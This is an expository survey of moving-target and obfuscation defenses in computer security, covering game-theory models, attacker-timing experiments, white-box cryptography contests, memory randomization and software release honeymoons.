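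A defender who does not know how much the attacker has seen may struggle to choose a plan. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) explains that the best plan against an attacker who has watched the patrols could differ from the best plan against one who has not. The gallery and shop example avoids this problem because the thief's gain is the defender's loss. Watching the gallery three quarters of the time is also the safest plan against a clever thief who has never seen the guard. But the interests of real attackers and defenders are often not exactly opposed, so *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) compares attackers who see the current defense, attackers who see nothing and attackers who estimate the odds from what they have observed.

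Well-chosen odds do not get worse for the defender as attackers study them, but the defender still loses 0.75 per night, and a thief who can come back every night will eventually rob somebody.

### The price of a failed attempt

Suppose a defender has five detectors and picks one at random for each attempt, and the attacker's method gets past exactly one of them. A single attempt succeeds 20% of the time. If failures have no consequences, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If the defender bans or arrests the attacker after the first failure, the chance stays at 20%.

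Most defenders fall between these two. If each failure leads to a ban with probability *q*, and the attacker otherwise keeps trying, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8*q*). That chance is 71% if a tenth of failures lead to a ban, and 33% if half do. The same calculation applies to a company that picks at random among several AI safety filters for each request.

Redrawing for every attempt is a mistake against this attacker and may help them a great deal, because it gives them a fresh 20% chance each time. If the defender had drawn one detector and kept it, the attack would have a 20% chance of working, and repeating it would not improve that chance. Redrawing does slightly slow a stronger attacker who has five attacks, one for each detector. That attacker gets past a fixed detector in three attempts on average and never needs more than five, while redrawing raises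 the average to five and removes the upper limit.

Moving a system around can also make failure worse for attackers. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, points out that attackers have to keep scanning a system that keeps changing, which gives the defender more activity to monitor. BCS made a similar argument about secrecy.

### When moving helps the attacker

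In *Quantitative Evaluation of Dynamic Platform Techniques as a Defensive Mechanism*, Okhravi, Riordan and Carter (2014) tested a moving defense on real machines, and the results were so odd that they first suspected a mistake in the data. Their system moved a running program to a different, randomly chosen operating system every 40 to 60 seconds. They attacked it with two real exploits, which between them worked on three of the five operating systems. The attacker's goal was to control whichever system was running the program for *T* continuous seconds. They ran 300 trials of 15 minutes for each setup.

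Adding more operating systems reduced the attacker's success when *T* was above 120 seconds but increased it when *T* was between 60 and 120 seconds. An attacker who needs control only briefly benefits from a larger pool, because the pool is more likely to contain a vulnerable system and the program will eventually move to it. An attacker who needs control for longer needs the program to move through several vulnerable systems in a row. With three of the five systems vulnerable and no immediate repeats, the chance that any one stop is vulnerable is 60%, falling to 30% for two in a row and 15% for three.

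Okhravi and colleagues also ran the program on three operating systems at once and let the majority decide. This weakened the defense against short goals, because seven of the ten possible trios contain at least two vulnerable systems, so the attacker's success rate started at 70%. The most effective measure was wiping each system and restoring it to a clean state before using it again. With this cleaning, the attacker never achieved a goal that required more than 60 seconds, the longest time the program spent on one system. They recommended that every defense of this type include it. Their attacker did not adapt, and they left attackers who change tactics to later work.

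A similar warning comes from Sandia National Laboratories, where Anderson and Mitchell (2015), in *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, modeled an intruder who wants to stay hidden in a system for a long time. The defender rotates among *o* configurations, and each move wipes out the intruder's software, so the intruder has to plant it again. The chance of success is

*a* = (1 − (1 − *e*)^*o*) × (1 − *p*)^*i*, with *i* = (*c*/*h*) × (*o*/2).

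*e* is the chance that the intruder has an exploit for any given configuration, *p* is the chance that the defender notices each time the intruder plants the software, *c* is how long the intruder needs to stay, and *h* is the time between moves. The part before the multiplication sign is the chance that the intruder has at least one working exploit, which rises with every configuration the defender adds. The rest is the chance of going unnoticed all *i* times, which falls as the defender adds configurations.

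Suppose an intruder needs 24 hours, the defense moves every hour, and the intruder has a 10% chance of having an exploit for each configuration and a 1% chance of being detected each time. With one configuration, which means no movement, the intruder succeeds about 9% of the time. With six, this rises to 23%. It doesn't fall back below its starting level until the defender has 19 configurations, and with 50 it is only 0.2%. A defender who has only a handful of configurations would do better not to move.

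All of the benefit in this model comes from detection. If *p* is zero, every extra configuration helps the intruder. The formula is crude because it assumes that the exploits are independent, although related systems often share flaws, and that the defender gets no better at spotting the intruder. But it agrees with the calculations on retries that randomness helps little unless failed or repeated attempts have consequences for the attacker.

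Moving a defense can still be sensible. Wright, Venkatesan and colleagues (2016), in *Moving Target Defense Against DDoS Attacks*, simulated attacks that flood a web service with traffic to knock it offline, and let the attacker and defender choose among strategies from earlier research. They found evidence that moving the servers in advance can be strategically stable, meaning neither side would gain by switching strategies on its own.

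### Attackers who learn the pattern

A moving defense may follow a pattern, and an adaptive attacker can learn the pattern even if each position soon goes out of date. Winterrose, Carter and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses*, simulated this with the same five operating systems that Okhravi and colleagues had used. In each match, the defender ran one system and the attacker put one unit of work into developing an exploit, which took about 25 units to finish. A finished exploit always worked on its target system, and it worked on any other system with a probability equal to the pair's score for shared code. Fedora and Gentoo, both versions of Linux, scored 0.87 with each other, while FreeBSD, which is not Linux, scored below 0.04 with every other system. The attacker earned nothing until it had succeeded in three matches in a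 row.

The study compared two ways of choosing the operating system. One rotated through Fedora, Debian and FreeBSD in a fixed order, which made consecutive systems as different as possible. The other chose at random among all five systems, never the same one twice in a row. A population of 30 attacker strategies played against each defense for 100 generations. The most successful strategies survived and recombined, in a process of trial and error loosely based on evolution.

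In games of 75 matches, the fixed rotation was the better defense. It put FreeBSD into every run of three, so an attacker without a FreeBSD exploit rarely got through. Random choice left FreeBSD out of about 45% of such runs, and attackers learned to concentrate on Linux and wait for a run without FreeBSD. Random choice was better in games of 125 matches. Three exploits at 25 units each take about 75 matches to develop, and an attacker who had all three beat the rotation every time. Attackers facing the rotation also learned to put the most work into FreeBSD, the system the defender relied on. Attackers did better in longer games against both defenses, so random choice slowed the loss of security but did not prevent it.

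A study of power grids found a similar result. Grid operators check meter readings against a model of the network, and an attacker who knows the model can send false readings that fit it. To prevent this, an operator can slightly change the electrical properties of some lines so that readings based on the old model no longer fit. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, simulated this defense on a standard test grid with 118 connection points. An existing method that calculates one best change for each situation caught about 96% of false readings from attackers who kept using the old model.

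Xiao and Weng then gave the attacker a record of past readings and a neural network to learn from them. Detection fell as the record grew. It fell fastest when the operator always chose the single best change, because similar situations kept producing similar changes. When the operator chose at random among up to five good alternatives, detection still fell, but more slowly, and it remained higher than under the other strategies once the attacker had a long record. They left open how the defense would fare against attackers who learn to recognize recurring configurations.

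Defenders must also decide how often to move. In *MTD-Playground*, Farhad, Tahera and colleagues (2026) built a small imitation of a company network that changed its internal routes at random every 10, 20 or 30 seconds. They reported attack success rates of 4–20% with changes every 10 seconds and 54–73% with changes every 30, but they calculated these rates from a formula rather than by counting successful attacks. If the attacker needs eight seconds to scan and strike, and the routes change every *T* seconds, the formula gives a chance of (*T* − 8)/*T* that the scan is still valid. That is 20% for 10 seconds and 73% for 30. For an attacker who has to do this twice, the chance is squared, giving 4% and 54%.

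The results therefore depend heavily on the assumption that an attacker needs eight seconds. Farhad and colleagues calculated that an attacker who needs five would succeed 25% of the time against changes every 10 seconds. By the same formula, one who needs a single second would succeed 81% of the time. The defense also mostly delays attackers. With changes every 10 seconds, the attacker with the 4% success rate finishes in 311 seconds on average, compared with 63 seconds on a static network. Five minutes may be enough for an automatic response, but it is too short for one that depends on a person reading the logs the next morning. The defense also roughly doubled the load on the processor that controls the network, from 7.6% to 14.9%.

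Experts seem to have had doubts about randomizing the network for some time. Cho and colleagues describe a survey of 120 cyber defense specialists that covered 39 moving-target techniques. Randomizing memory addresses or instruction sets ranked best for cost and effectiveness, and randomizing the network ranked worst. The survey measured effectiveness only by how much work each technique made for attackers.

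### Running variants side by side

Defenders can also use variety without keeping anything secret. Evans and colleagues describe a system that runs two versions of a server together, sends every input to both and treats any difference in behavior as a possible attack. One version uses only memory addresses that begin with a 0, and the other only addresses that begin with a 1. An attack that relies on a particular address can be valid in at most one version, so the two will behave differently and the system will detect it. Attackers can know all of this in advance. Brute force, probing and incremental attacks all fail because there is no key to guess or leak, and defenders have no key to renew.

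The rule for handling disagreement makes a large difference. Okhravi and colleagues ran three operating systems together and settled disagreements by majority, which let the attacker win with seven trios out of ten. If the defender stopped whenever any of the three disagreed, only the one trio in which all three are vulnerable would let an attack through unnoticed. But stopping would suit an attacker who wants to disrupt the service. The defender could likewise run all five detectors on every attempt and block whatever any of them flagged. An attack that gets past only one would then fail however often the attacker repeated it. Running all five would take five times the computing and raise more false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs, independently of the others, the five together flag nearly 5%.

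Circumvention and deputy attacks can still work, since an attack that does not depend on memory addresses will affect both versions in the same way. The versions also have to stay closely in step, but programs that do several things at once may do them in a slightly different order each time, which looks like a disagreement even when nobody is attacking. The server also has to process every request twice, though Evans and colleagues note that the slowdown can be fairly small for servers that spend most of their time moving data in and out.

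## Experiments and contests that measure how long attackers take

Much of the theory assumes a speed for the attacker. Farhad and colleagues' results, for example, depended on assuming that an attacker needs eight seconds. Experimenters have instead measured speed by timing students, professional hackers and contest entrants.

### Students against obfuscated code

Ccecato, Di Penta and colleagues (2013), in *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency of source code obfuscation*, ran five experiments with 74 students from four universities. The students attacked two small Java programs, a car-racing game and a chat client, each a little over 1,000 lines long. Each student worked alone in two two-hour sessions, one per program. For each program, they had two tasks that involved finding something, such as the lines that count a car's laps, and two that involved tampering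 with the program, such as making the car never run out of fuel. They started from code that a tool had reconstructed from the finished program, as a man-at-the-end attacker would.

The experiments compared two kinds of obfuscation. Identifier renaming replaces the meaningful names in a program with random ones. Opaque predicates add false branches, guarded by conditions whose outcome never changes but is hard for a reader to work out. The added branches roughly tripled the length of the programs.

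| Tampering tasks | Successes on clear code | Successes on obfuscated code | Average minutes, clear | Average minutes, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming, master's students | 15 of 18 | 8 of 20 | 11.4 | 14.8 |
| Renaming, doctoral students | 33 of 38 | 24 of 40 | 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Opaque predicates, master's students | 21 of 32 | 22 of 28 | 5.6 | 8.6 |

Renaming cut the success rate from 86% to 53% across the two groups and made the finding tasks take about 2.6 times as long. Opaque predicates slowed tampering by about half but did not reduce success. The times cover only successful attempts, so they probably understate the delay from renaming, which made more students fail.

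Renaming, the simpler technique, worked better than opaque predicates, which surprised the researchers. To cheat, students had to find the right place in the code, and renaming removed the names that would have helped them find it. They did not need to understand every branch, and they could run the program to see which ones it used. The experiment may slightly understate how well opaque predicates work, though. The available tools for adding them produced programs that the reconstruction software could not handle, so the researchers used a version that it could. A real attacker's software might also have failed on those programs.

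Average times can mislead when everyone can use one published crack, so Ceccato and colleagues also compared the fastest successful student in each group. They emphasized cases in which renaming slowed the fastest student by a factor of 10 to 25, but their full results are more mixed. The fastest doctoral student with renamed code took ten minutes to let the car take a shortcut across the middle of the track, while the fastest with clear code took one. But on four of the eight tasks, the fastest doctoral student with renamed code was at least as quick as the fastest with clear code. Only about eleven people attempted each version, so luck strongly affects these comparisons. Even so, an obfuscation that doubles the average time may hardly delay the first break.

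More experienced students did better on both clear and obfuscated code, and the researchers found no significant evidence that experience reduced the effect of obfuscation. When every program was obfuscated with one of two methods, master's students in Trento succeeded in 15 of 20 tampering attempts, while bachelor's students in London succeeded in 2 of 38. These student results don't show how professionals would do.

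Students also found things faster in their second session than in their first, but the improvement was almost entirely on clear code. The researchers concluded that obfuscation limits how much of what attackers learn in one attack helps them in the next. The study's design gives this conclusion little support, because every student changed both program and treatment between sessions. Nobody attacked two programs protected in the same way, which is when earlier learning should help most.

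A later experiment with students tested VarMerge, a technique that obfuscates a program's data. Ceccato, Tonella and Tiella (2016), in *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques*, reported that VarMerge cut successful attacks per unit of time to a sixth. The choice of technique matters, and a more complicated one is not necessarily stronger.

### Professional teams and one amateur

Aspire, a research project funded by the European Union, built a tool that combines many software protections, then invited hackers to attack the protected software. Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues report in *Understanding the Behaviour of Hackers while Performing Attack Tasks* that three digital security companies each gave one of their own Android apps to a team of professional testers, who worked full-time for 30 days. The apps were a media player, a license manager and a one-time password generator,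 and the largest had 338,000 lines of code.

The testers' employers would not allow screen recording, and the teams' reports never gave the share of time spent on each activity, so the study mainly describes how professionals work rather than how long they take to break a protection. The testers put a lot of effort into preparation, such as adapting tools to the phone's operating system, and they wanted attacks they could automate and repeat. They also guessed which protections they faced and chose the path that seemed to need the least effort.

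The project also put eight small programs online, each containing a hidden 64-character key, and offered €200 to the first person to extract each key. One experienced amateur was the first to break five of them, and nobody broke the other three. Those three all depended on a server, which either supplied part of the program while it ran or checked the key one character at a time. This fits Swire's reply to Aitel that an attacker has less freedom when some of the software runs on another person's machine. But some of the three may have lasted because nobody tried very hard. The prize was small, and the amateur reported trouble with a networking library, probably because of how he had set up his device.

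Unlike the students, the amateur could reuse what he had learned, and he told the researchers that he had extracted a key with a strategy that had worked before. Scrambling the programs again would not have stopped him. The tool gave every copy different random values, but Ceccato and colleagues checked that these differences did not force attackers to change their method, since that would have distorted the analysis. Their check confirmed that scrambling a program again does not always require attackers to find a new approach.

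### Telling attackers about the decoys

A decoy is a fake machine that wastes an intruder's time and raises an alarm when touched. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) tested whether decoys lose their value once intruders know about them, as Swire's covered pit does. The participants were professional red-teamers, whose job is to attack clients' networks and report the weaknesses.

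The analysis covered 123 participants. Each spent a day attacking a private copy of the same simulated company network, which had 50 real machines. For about half of them, the network also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans much as real machines did but resisted every attempt to break in. Some participants in each group received a short warning that there might be deception on the network.

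| Group | People | Average alerts for one common exploit against real machines | Average successful exploits reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 3.87 | 8.4 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 3.82 | 4.8 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.90 | 2.3 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 0.87 | 1.9 |

The decoys still worked after the warning, and on several measures they worked better. Just over half of these participants' commands that named a target's address included a decoy's address. Only one participant correctly identified any decoy, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys and complained that the warning "really screwed with my head". The paper's combined average of 1.4 successful exploits for the two decoy groups is inconsistent with its separate figures for each group.

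The warning seems to have made people less careful at first. Warned participants set off their first decoy alarm after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for unwarned ones. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned participants went looking for the deception. Everyone who faced decoys set off an alarm before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine. In Schwartau's terms, the decoys kept the detection time short, which would give a defender most of the day to respond.

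A warning without actual decoys had no statistically significant effect. Some participants blamed their failures on traps that did not exist, and the researchers suspect that a bluff would work better on a real network, where many things fail for ordinary reasons. For now, the evidence favors using actual decoys.

The size of these effects is uncertain. The researchers compared the groups on many measures and left out the non-significant comparisons for lack of space, so a few of the reported differences may be due to chance. Their summary also says that participants facing decoys stole significantly fewer files, but that result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Thirteen people without decoys took valuable files, compared with six who faced decoys.

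The warning was also vague, whereas Kerckhoffs's rule would require telling attackers how the decoys work. An attacker who knew that the decoys answer scans but nothing else could look for that behavior. More than half of the participants said that their usual jobs last a week or longer, which leaves more time to notice it. The experiment shows that attackers can remain uncertain for a day after being warned about decoys, but it doesn't test whether they would remain uncertain if they were told how the decoys work.

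Deception on the machines themselves also did well in an experiment by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, *The Moonraker Study*, which found it effective at preventing participants from completing a data-theft task on a virtual network.

### A moving network and a recorded attack

Van Leeuwen, Stout and Urias of Sandia National Laboratories tested a defense that keeps giving a company's machines new random network addresses in *Empirical Assessment of Network-based Moving Target Defense Approaches*. They called this a red-team assessment, but nobody attacked the network live. Instead, they scripted one of the real-world attacks that Sandia's red team had recreated and replayed it with the defense off and then on.

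| Step of the attack | Defense off | Defense on |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the network | Completed | Thwarted |
| Get a victim to download a malicious file | Completed | Partially completed |
| Run the exploit on the victim's machine | Completed | Completed |
| Install software that spreads | Completed | Partially thwarted |
| Take remote control | Completed | Partially thwarted |
| Send data out | Completed | Partially thwarted |

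"Partially thwarted" means the defender could stop the step with additional information or action. As Van Leeuwen and colleagues had expected, changing addresses did not stop the exploit once it had reached a machine. The defense had little effect on ordinary users, adding about 30 milliseconds of delay without noticeably slowing the servers.

It is hard to tell how much of the protection came from changing addresses. The system also kept a list of which machines could communicate, which mostly let workstations contact servers but not each other. The scan failed because machines did not respond to unknown machines. The later steps would have exposed the intruder because they required connections that were not on the list. A network with fixed addresses and the same list might have done just as well, but the researchers did not test one.

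A recorded attack also cannot adapt. The researchers acknowledged that a live attacker whose scan failed would probably try something else. A live attacker might also start from inside the network. The test shows which steps the defense interferes with, but it doesn't measure how long an adaptive attacker would take to break the defense.

### Contests to extract a hidden key

A payment app may have to keep a cryptographic key in software on a phone that an attacker controls. White-box cryptography is meant to blend the key into the code so thoroughly that nobody can extract it. In the WhibOx contests, which test how well this works, designers publish source code containing a hidden key, and anybody can download it and try to recover the key. WhibOx's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge* (2017) explains that some companies had developed products that relied on secret techniques for security.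 The contest therefore let designers keep their methods secret too.

The first two contests used AES, a standard cipher, and the next two used ECDSA, a standard digital signature method. Wikipedia's *White-box cryptography* gives results for all four.

| Year | Target | Entries | Unbroken at the close | Longest survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES | 94 | 0 | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES | 27 | 3 | 51 days |
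| 2021 | ECDSA | 97 | 0 | 35 hours |
| 2024 | ECDSA | 47 | 0 | Almost 5 days |

The longest survival time is a poor guide to how long a typical entry lasted. In 2017, an entry that lasted *n* days earned *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points, so the winner's 406 points correspond to 28 days and the runner-up's 78 points to 12. The scoreboard lists only ten designers whose entries lasted at least one day.

Three programs survived the 2019 contest, but the organizers' slides, WhibOx (2019), show that many designers submitted their programs just before the deadline, which left only three weeks for attacks before the contest closed. Louis Goubin, Matthieu Rivain and Junwei Wang, who had been on the team that broke the 2017 winner, later broke all three survivors. Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko of the University of Luxembourg won in both years.

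When a contest repeated a target, the best entry lasted longer the second time. The record rose from 28 days to 51 for AES, and from 35 hours to almost five days for ECDSA. Designers seem to have learned as well as attackers, since one would expect the times to shrink if only attackers had learned. However, two pairs of contests are weak evidence, and the entrants changed. The drop between 2019 and 2021 probably comes from the switch from AES to ECDSA, since researchers had published very little on protecting ECDSA in this way.

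An entry's survival time may also overstate how long it took to break. An attacker who submitted a key received the points the entry had earned so far. Under the 2017 rules, the same key was worth 55 points on day 10 and 210 on day 20. An attacker who expected no rival therefore had a reason to wait, though the scores don't show whether anyone did.

### When software does the attacker's work

Attackers in the 2021 contest did not have to understand most of the programs they broke. Barbu, Beullens and colleagues (2022), in *ECDSA White-Box Implementations*, explain how a team from the security company IDEMIA approached the 97 entries. Heavy obfuscation made reading each program far too slow, so the team wrote attacks that could run on any entry automatically. One simply watched what the program passed to a standard arithmetic library, and it broke 32% of the entries. A set of tests for poorly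 chosen random numbers broke 72%. (The two groups overlap.)

The team broke 92 entries, and two rival teams broke 90 and 85, according to WhibOx (2021). One of the two best entries could also be attacked automatically, while the other was broken only after someone worked out its structure. In a sense, the obfuscation succeeded, because it made the code too tedious to read, but the attackers found methods that did not depend on reading it. A designer who judged the program's strength by how many hours a person would need to understand it would have badly overestimated how long it would take to break.

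AI could also automate the reading. The students, the red-teamers and the Aspire hackers all worked without today's language models, so their times show how long the work takes people with older tools. How much of the delay would remain depends on which part of the work AI speeds up.

Doctoral students needed 4.8 minutes on average to find something in clear code and 12.5 minutes when the names had been changed. If AI made every part of an attack ten times faster, these times would fall to about 29 and 75 seconds. Obfuscation would still multiply the attacker's time by 2.6, but the delay would shrink from nearly eight minutes to 46 seconds. The delay matters more than the multiple to a defender who needs time to detect and respond. If AI were especially good at guessing what renamed code does, the multiple would fall too.

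Automation also makes unreliable attackers more dangerous. The London students succeeded in about one tampering attempt in twenty. A program with the same success rate could make 100 attempts overnight, and if the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 99.4%. A man-at-the-end attacker loses nothing when an attempt fails. In practice, attempts by the same model would probably fail for similar reasons, so the chance of success would be lower.

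A good experiment would give people and AI agents the same programs, with and without obfuscation, and record the time to first success and the resources used in failed attempts. If an agent were faster than people on obfuscated code, that would not by itself show that AI had weakened the obfuscation, because the agent might have the same advantage on unobfuscated code.

### Learning, sharing and incentives

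None of these experiments followed attackers for long enough to measure how a defense's effect decays. Ceccato's students had four hours in total, the red-teamers had a day, and the professional Aspire teams had 30 days with a single app. The WhibOx contests lasted four to five months, but attackers usually lost interest in an entry once somebody had extracted its key. Nobody timed the same attackers against a series of new versions to see how much of their learning carried over.

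The experiments also kept attackers from helping one another. Supervisors stopped the students from collaborating, and the red-teamers worked behind dividers and were told not to discuss the task. Isolating attackers helps keep results independent, but it removes one of the main reasons secrecy fails. WhibOx allowed teams but did not require attackers to explain their methods, and rivals had a reason to keep good ones to themselves.

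Real attackers also have different incentives. Aspire paid €200 per program, and the whole prize fund for WhibOx in 2021 was $2,000. A criminal who expected to earn far more might have kept working on the programs that survived, so the small prizes make defenses look stronger than they are. But nobody in these experiments risked arrest, which may make defenses look weaker than they are, since Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expected people who faced real consequences to behave differently around decoys.

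Finally, the contests had no defenders making repairs, so they measured how long attackers took to find a bypass but not how long a company would take to close it. Suppose a company needs a week to replace a broken design. If each new design lasts 28 days, like the 2017 winner, attackers have a working bypass 20% of the time. If each lasts 35 hours, like the best of 2021, they have one 83% of the time.

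## Field records: memory randomization and fast-changing software

Makers of real products repair what attackers break, which nobody did in the contests, and this cycle of attack and repair can last for decades. One of the longest records of randomized defenses comes from computer memory.

### Why attackers need an address

When a program calls a function, it stores the address to return to afterwards. Many programs also copy users' input into a fixed-size space without checking that it fits. An attacker can send input long enough to overwrite the stored address, and the program then jumps to wherever the attacker chose. This attack, called a buffer overflow, works only if the attacker knows the address of something useful.

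The memory address an attacker needed used to be the same on every machine that ran the same software. Shmatikov's *Address Space Layout Randomization* gives the example of the Slammer worm, which used identical code to infect 75,000 database servers. Address space layout randomization gives each machine a different memory layout. If each of those servers had picked one of 65,536 positions at random, a worm that tried one address once per server would have infected about one of them.

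PaX, an early version of memory randomization for Linux, shifted three areas of memory each time a program started, moving each whole area by its own random offset. One area held the program's own code and data, another held shared libraries and working memory, and the third was the stack, which holds return addresses. On 32-bit processors, the offset for the library area had only 16 random bits. PaX could not randomize the last 12 bits of an address, which give a position within a page of memory, and it left the top four unchanged so that large blocks would still fit.

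OpenBSD and Linux had memory randomization for several years before Windows Vista became the first version of Windows to include it by default. *An analysis of Address Space Layout Randomization on Windows Vista* found flaws that made Vista's randomization less effective.

### Guessing the layout

The four-minute guessing attack that Evans and colleagues cited was on PaX. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, ran it against the Apache web server after adding an overflow modeled on a real one in an Oracle module. PaX also prevented any page of memory from being both writable and executable, so the server would not run code that an attacker had inserted. The attack therefore used code already in the standard library that every Unix program loads.

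The researchers sent the server overlong requests, each with a guess at the address of a function that makes a program pause. A wrong guess crashed one of the server's worker processes, and the server replaced it with another that had the same memory layout. A right guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds. Because PaX moved the whole library as a block, they could then calculate the address of a function that runs any command. The attack took an average of 216 seconds over ten trials, ranging from 29 to 810.

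A poster named Brad objected on the Dailydave mailing list that the test conditions were optimum and unrealistic, because the server accepted 150 connections at once and other programs would not. The test was fair to Apache, since 150 was its default setting, but the objection matters for other software. If the speed of guessing is proportional to the number of connections, the attack would have taken about nine hours against a server that handled one at a time.

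PaX's developers had suggested adding a monitor that reacts to crashes. Shacham and colleagues doubted this would help, because a monitor that shuts the server down lets attackers take a website offline whenever they like, and one that acts after ten crashes in a minute allows nine guesses a minute. They seem to have been too pessimistic about the slower attack. At nine guesses a minute, the attack would take two and a half days on average, which is a useful delay if somebody reads the crash log.

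Longer addresses made simple guessing impractical. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit machines to have at least 40 random bits, which would take about 115 years on average to guess at the speed of their attack. Re-randomizing the layout after every guess at most doubles the attacker's work, whereas going from 16 random bits to 40 multiplies it by almost 17 million. Programs that ran in 32-bit mode on 64-bit machines remained as easy to attack as before.

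### From guesses to leaks

An attacker who can read an address does not have to guess it. Shacham and colleagues already knew of a technique for making a program leak a return address from its stack. With PaX, one such address was enough to locate everything else in the same area of memory.

Defenders responded by shuffling smaller pieces, such as individual functions, so that one address would reveal less. Sadeghi (2017), in *Moving Targets vs. Moving Adversaries*, describes how attackers got around this too, using "just-in-time" return-oriented programming. They start from one leaked pointer, read the running program's code out of memory, and build the attack from fragments they find there. Sadeghi concluded that a single leaked code pointer could defeat any shuffling of code, however fine.

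The next defenses, such as Readactor, were designed to stop attackers from reading code at all. But a program's data also contains pointers to its code, which attackers can use to infer the code's layout. Readactor's successor was designed to hide those pointers as well. Sadeghi thought preventing every kind of leak was difficult in general and expected the arms race to continue.

Operating systems now randomize the memory layout of their core, the kernel, usually when the machine starts. Guessing an address wrong can crash the whole machine, so guessing is slow and conspicuous. But the layout normally stays the same until the next restart, so an attacker who obtains a kernel address can keep using it until then.

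### What memory randomization still buys

With randomization, an attacker still often needs a leak as well as a flaw that gives control, and has to use the leak again on each machine. This adds much more work to writing an attack than to repeating it, because software can repeat it automatically. A worm like Slammer, which sent the same code to every machine, would now need a leak that works on every machine.

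This extra work is hard to measure. The prices brokers pay for exploits don't isolate it, because they also reflect the difficulty of finding the flaw, the device's other protections and buyers' demand. Randomization also often came with other protections. Shacham and colleagues called overflow protection "largely orthogonal" to randomization, since measures such as placing a check value beside the return address would have stopped their attack even without randomization. The effect of banning inserted code from running is harder to separate, because the ban forces attackers to use existing code and randomization hides where that code is, so each makes the other more useful.

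A fall in memory attacks could also have causes unrelated to these defenses. *SoK*, a review of AI and software flaws (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), cites Android's move to programming languages that prevent most memory errors. These errors made up 76% of the flaws in the Android platform in 2019 and less than 20% in 2025.

The small share of flaws that attackers exploit is also weak evidence about randomization. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. Randomization may have protected some of the rest, but many flaws don't involve memory addresses, and attackers don't need most of the ones that do.

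AI may be reducing the work of writing exploits. Lbath and colleagues cite a test in which the AI company Anthropic compared two models' ability to exploit flaws in browser engines. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use, produced a complete exploit in 14% of attempts. GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, did so in 12% of 410 attempts. The comparison does not show how many failures were due to randomization.

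### The honeymoon of new software

Software also changes for reasons unrelated to defense, and new code may be safer for a while simply because attackers do not know it yet. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) looked for this effect in 700 releases of 38 popular products, including operating systems, browsers and server programs. It compared the time from each release to its first publicly reported exploitable flaw with the time from that flaw to the second.

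Ordinary bugs turn up fastest just after a release, because users soon run into the obvious ones. Exploitable flaws did not follow this pattern. In 431 releases, or 62%, the wait from release to the first flaw was longer than the wait from the first flaw to the second. The median wait for the first flaw, which Clark and colleagues called the honeymoon, was 110 days. The median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54, and for major releases the ratio was 1.8.

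The effect is weaker than it appears from these figures. If flaws appeared at a steady random rate, the first wait would be longer than the second in about half of releases, so 62% is moderately above chance. In 2004 the share was 49%. Many releases also shipped with a flaw already published for an earlier version. When Clark and colleagues included these cases, the median wait fell to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0, so the typical release had no honeymoon.

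Clark and colleagues attributed the honeymoon mainly to attackers' unfamiliarity with the software. The ratio was almost twice as high when the first flaw was in new code as when it also affected earlier versions, which supports their explanation. But 77% of first flaws did affect earlier versions, and honeymoons were just as common among those. Attackers had already had time to study that code, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. Users may also take months to adopt a new release, which gives attackers less reason to hurry. Clark and colleagues also suggested that the first flaw draws other attackers to the product. That would shorten the second wait and raise the ratio even if being new gave the code no protection.

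Windows shows how much a product's age can distort comparisons of flaw counts. Vista had 66 flaws in its first year, while Windows XP had 119 that same year. Microsoft credited its new development process for the difference, but XP was six years old by then and had only 28 flaws in its own first year.

If secrecy kept attackers unfamiliar with a product, closed software should have longer honeymoons. It did not.

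| | Releases | Median wait for the first flaw | Median ratio of first wait to second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | 508 | 115 days | 1.23 |
| Closed source | 171 | 98 days | 1.48 |

The products differed in many ways besides openness, so a gap of 17 days is weak evidence that open code is safer. The overall median ratio of 1.54 is also higher than the medians of both groups, when it should lie between them, and the 21 releases missing from the table are probably too few to explain this.

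### Firefox changes every six weeks

A product that changes constantly might never leave its honeymoon period. Mozilla made this testable in June 2011, when it began releasing a new version of its Firefox browser every six weeks. Earlier versions had spent up to two years in testing. For large organizations, Mozilla also maintained an extended version that received security fixes for a year but no new features.

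In *Moving Targets* (2014), Clark, Collis and colleagues compared Firefox's rapid releases with its extended ones. Each rapid release added 290,000 lines of code on average and removed 160,000, which changed about a tenth of the browser. While both versions were available, 465 known flaws affected the rapid releases. The extended releases had 420 of the same flaws and no others, so those 420 were in older, shared code. Of the 45 flaws that affected only the rapid releases, only five came from the version that was current when they became public.

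Across Firefox versions 5 to 20, an average of about 3% of the flaws affecting a version were found in its new code while that version was current. Clark and colleagues took this as evidence that attackers need time to learn new code, and that frequent releases gave Firefox repeated honeymoon periods.

Part of that 97% is to be expected, because only about a tenth of the browser was new in each release. Even if flaws were equally easy to find in old and new code, attackers would have found most of them in the old code. The flaws that originated in rapid releases are more informative. Of these, 41.5% became public while the version that introduced them was still current. The rest stayed undisclosed for at least six weeks after release, even though anyone could read the code for up to 18 weeks before it. New code therefore seems to have had some protection, but much less than 97% implies.

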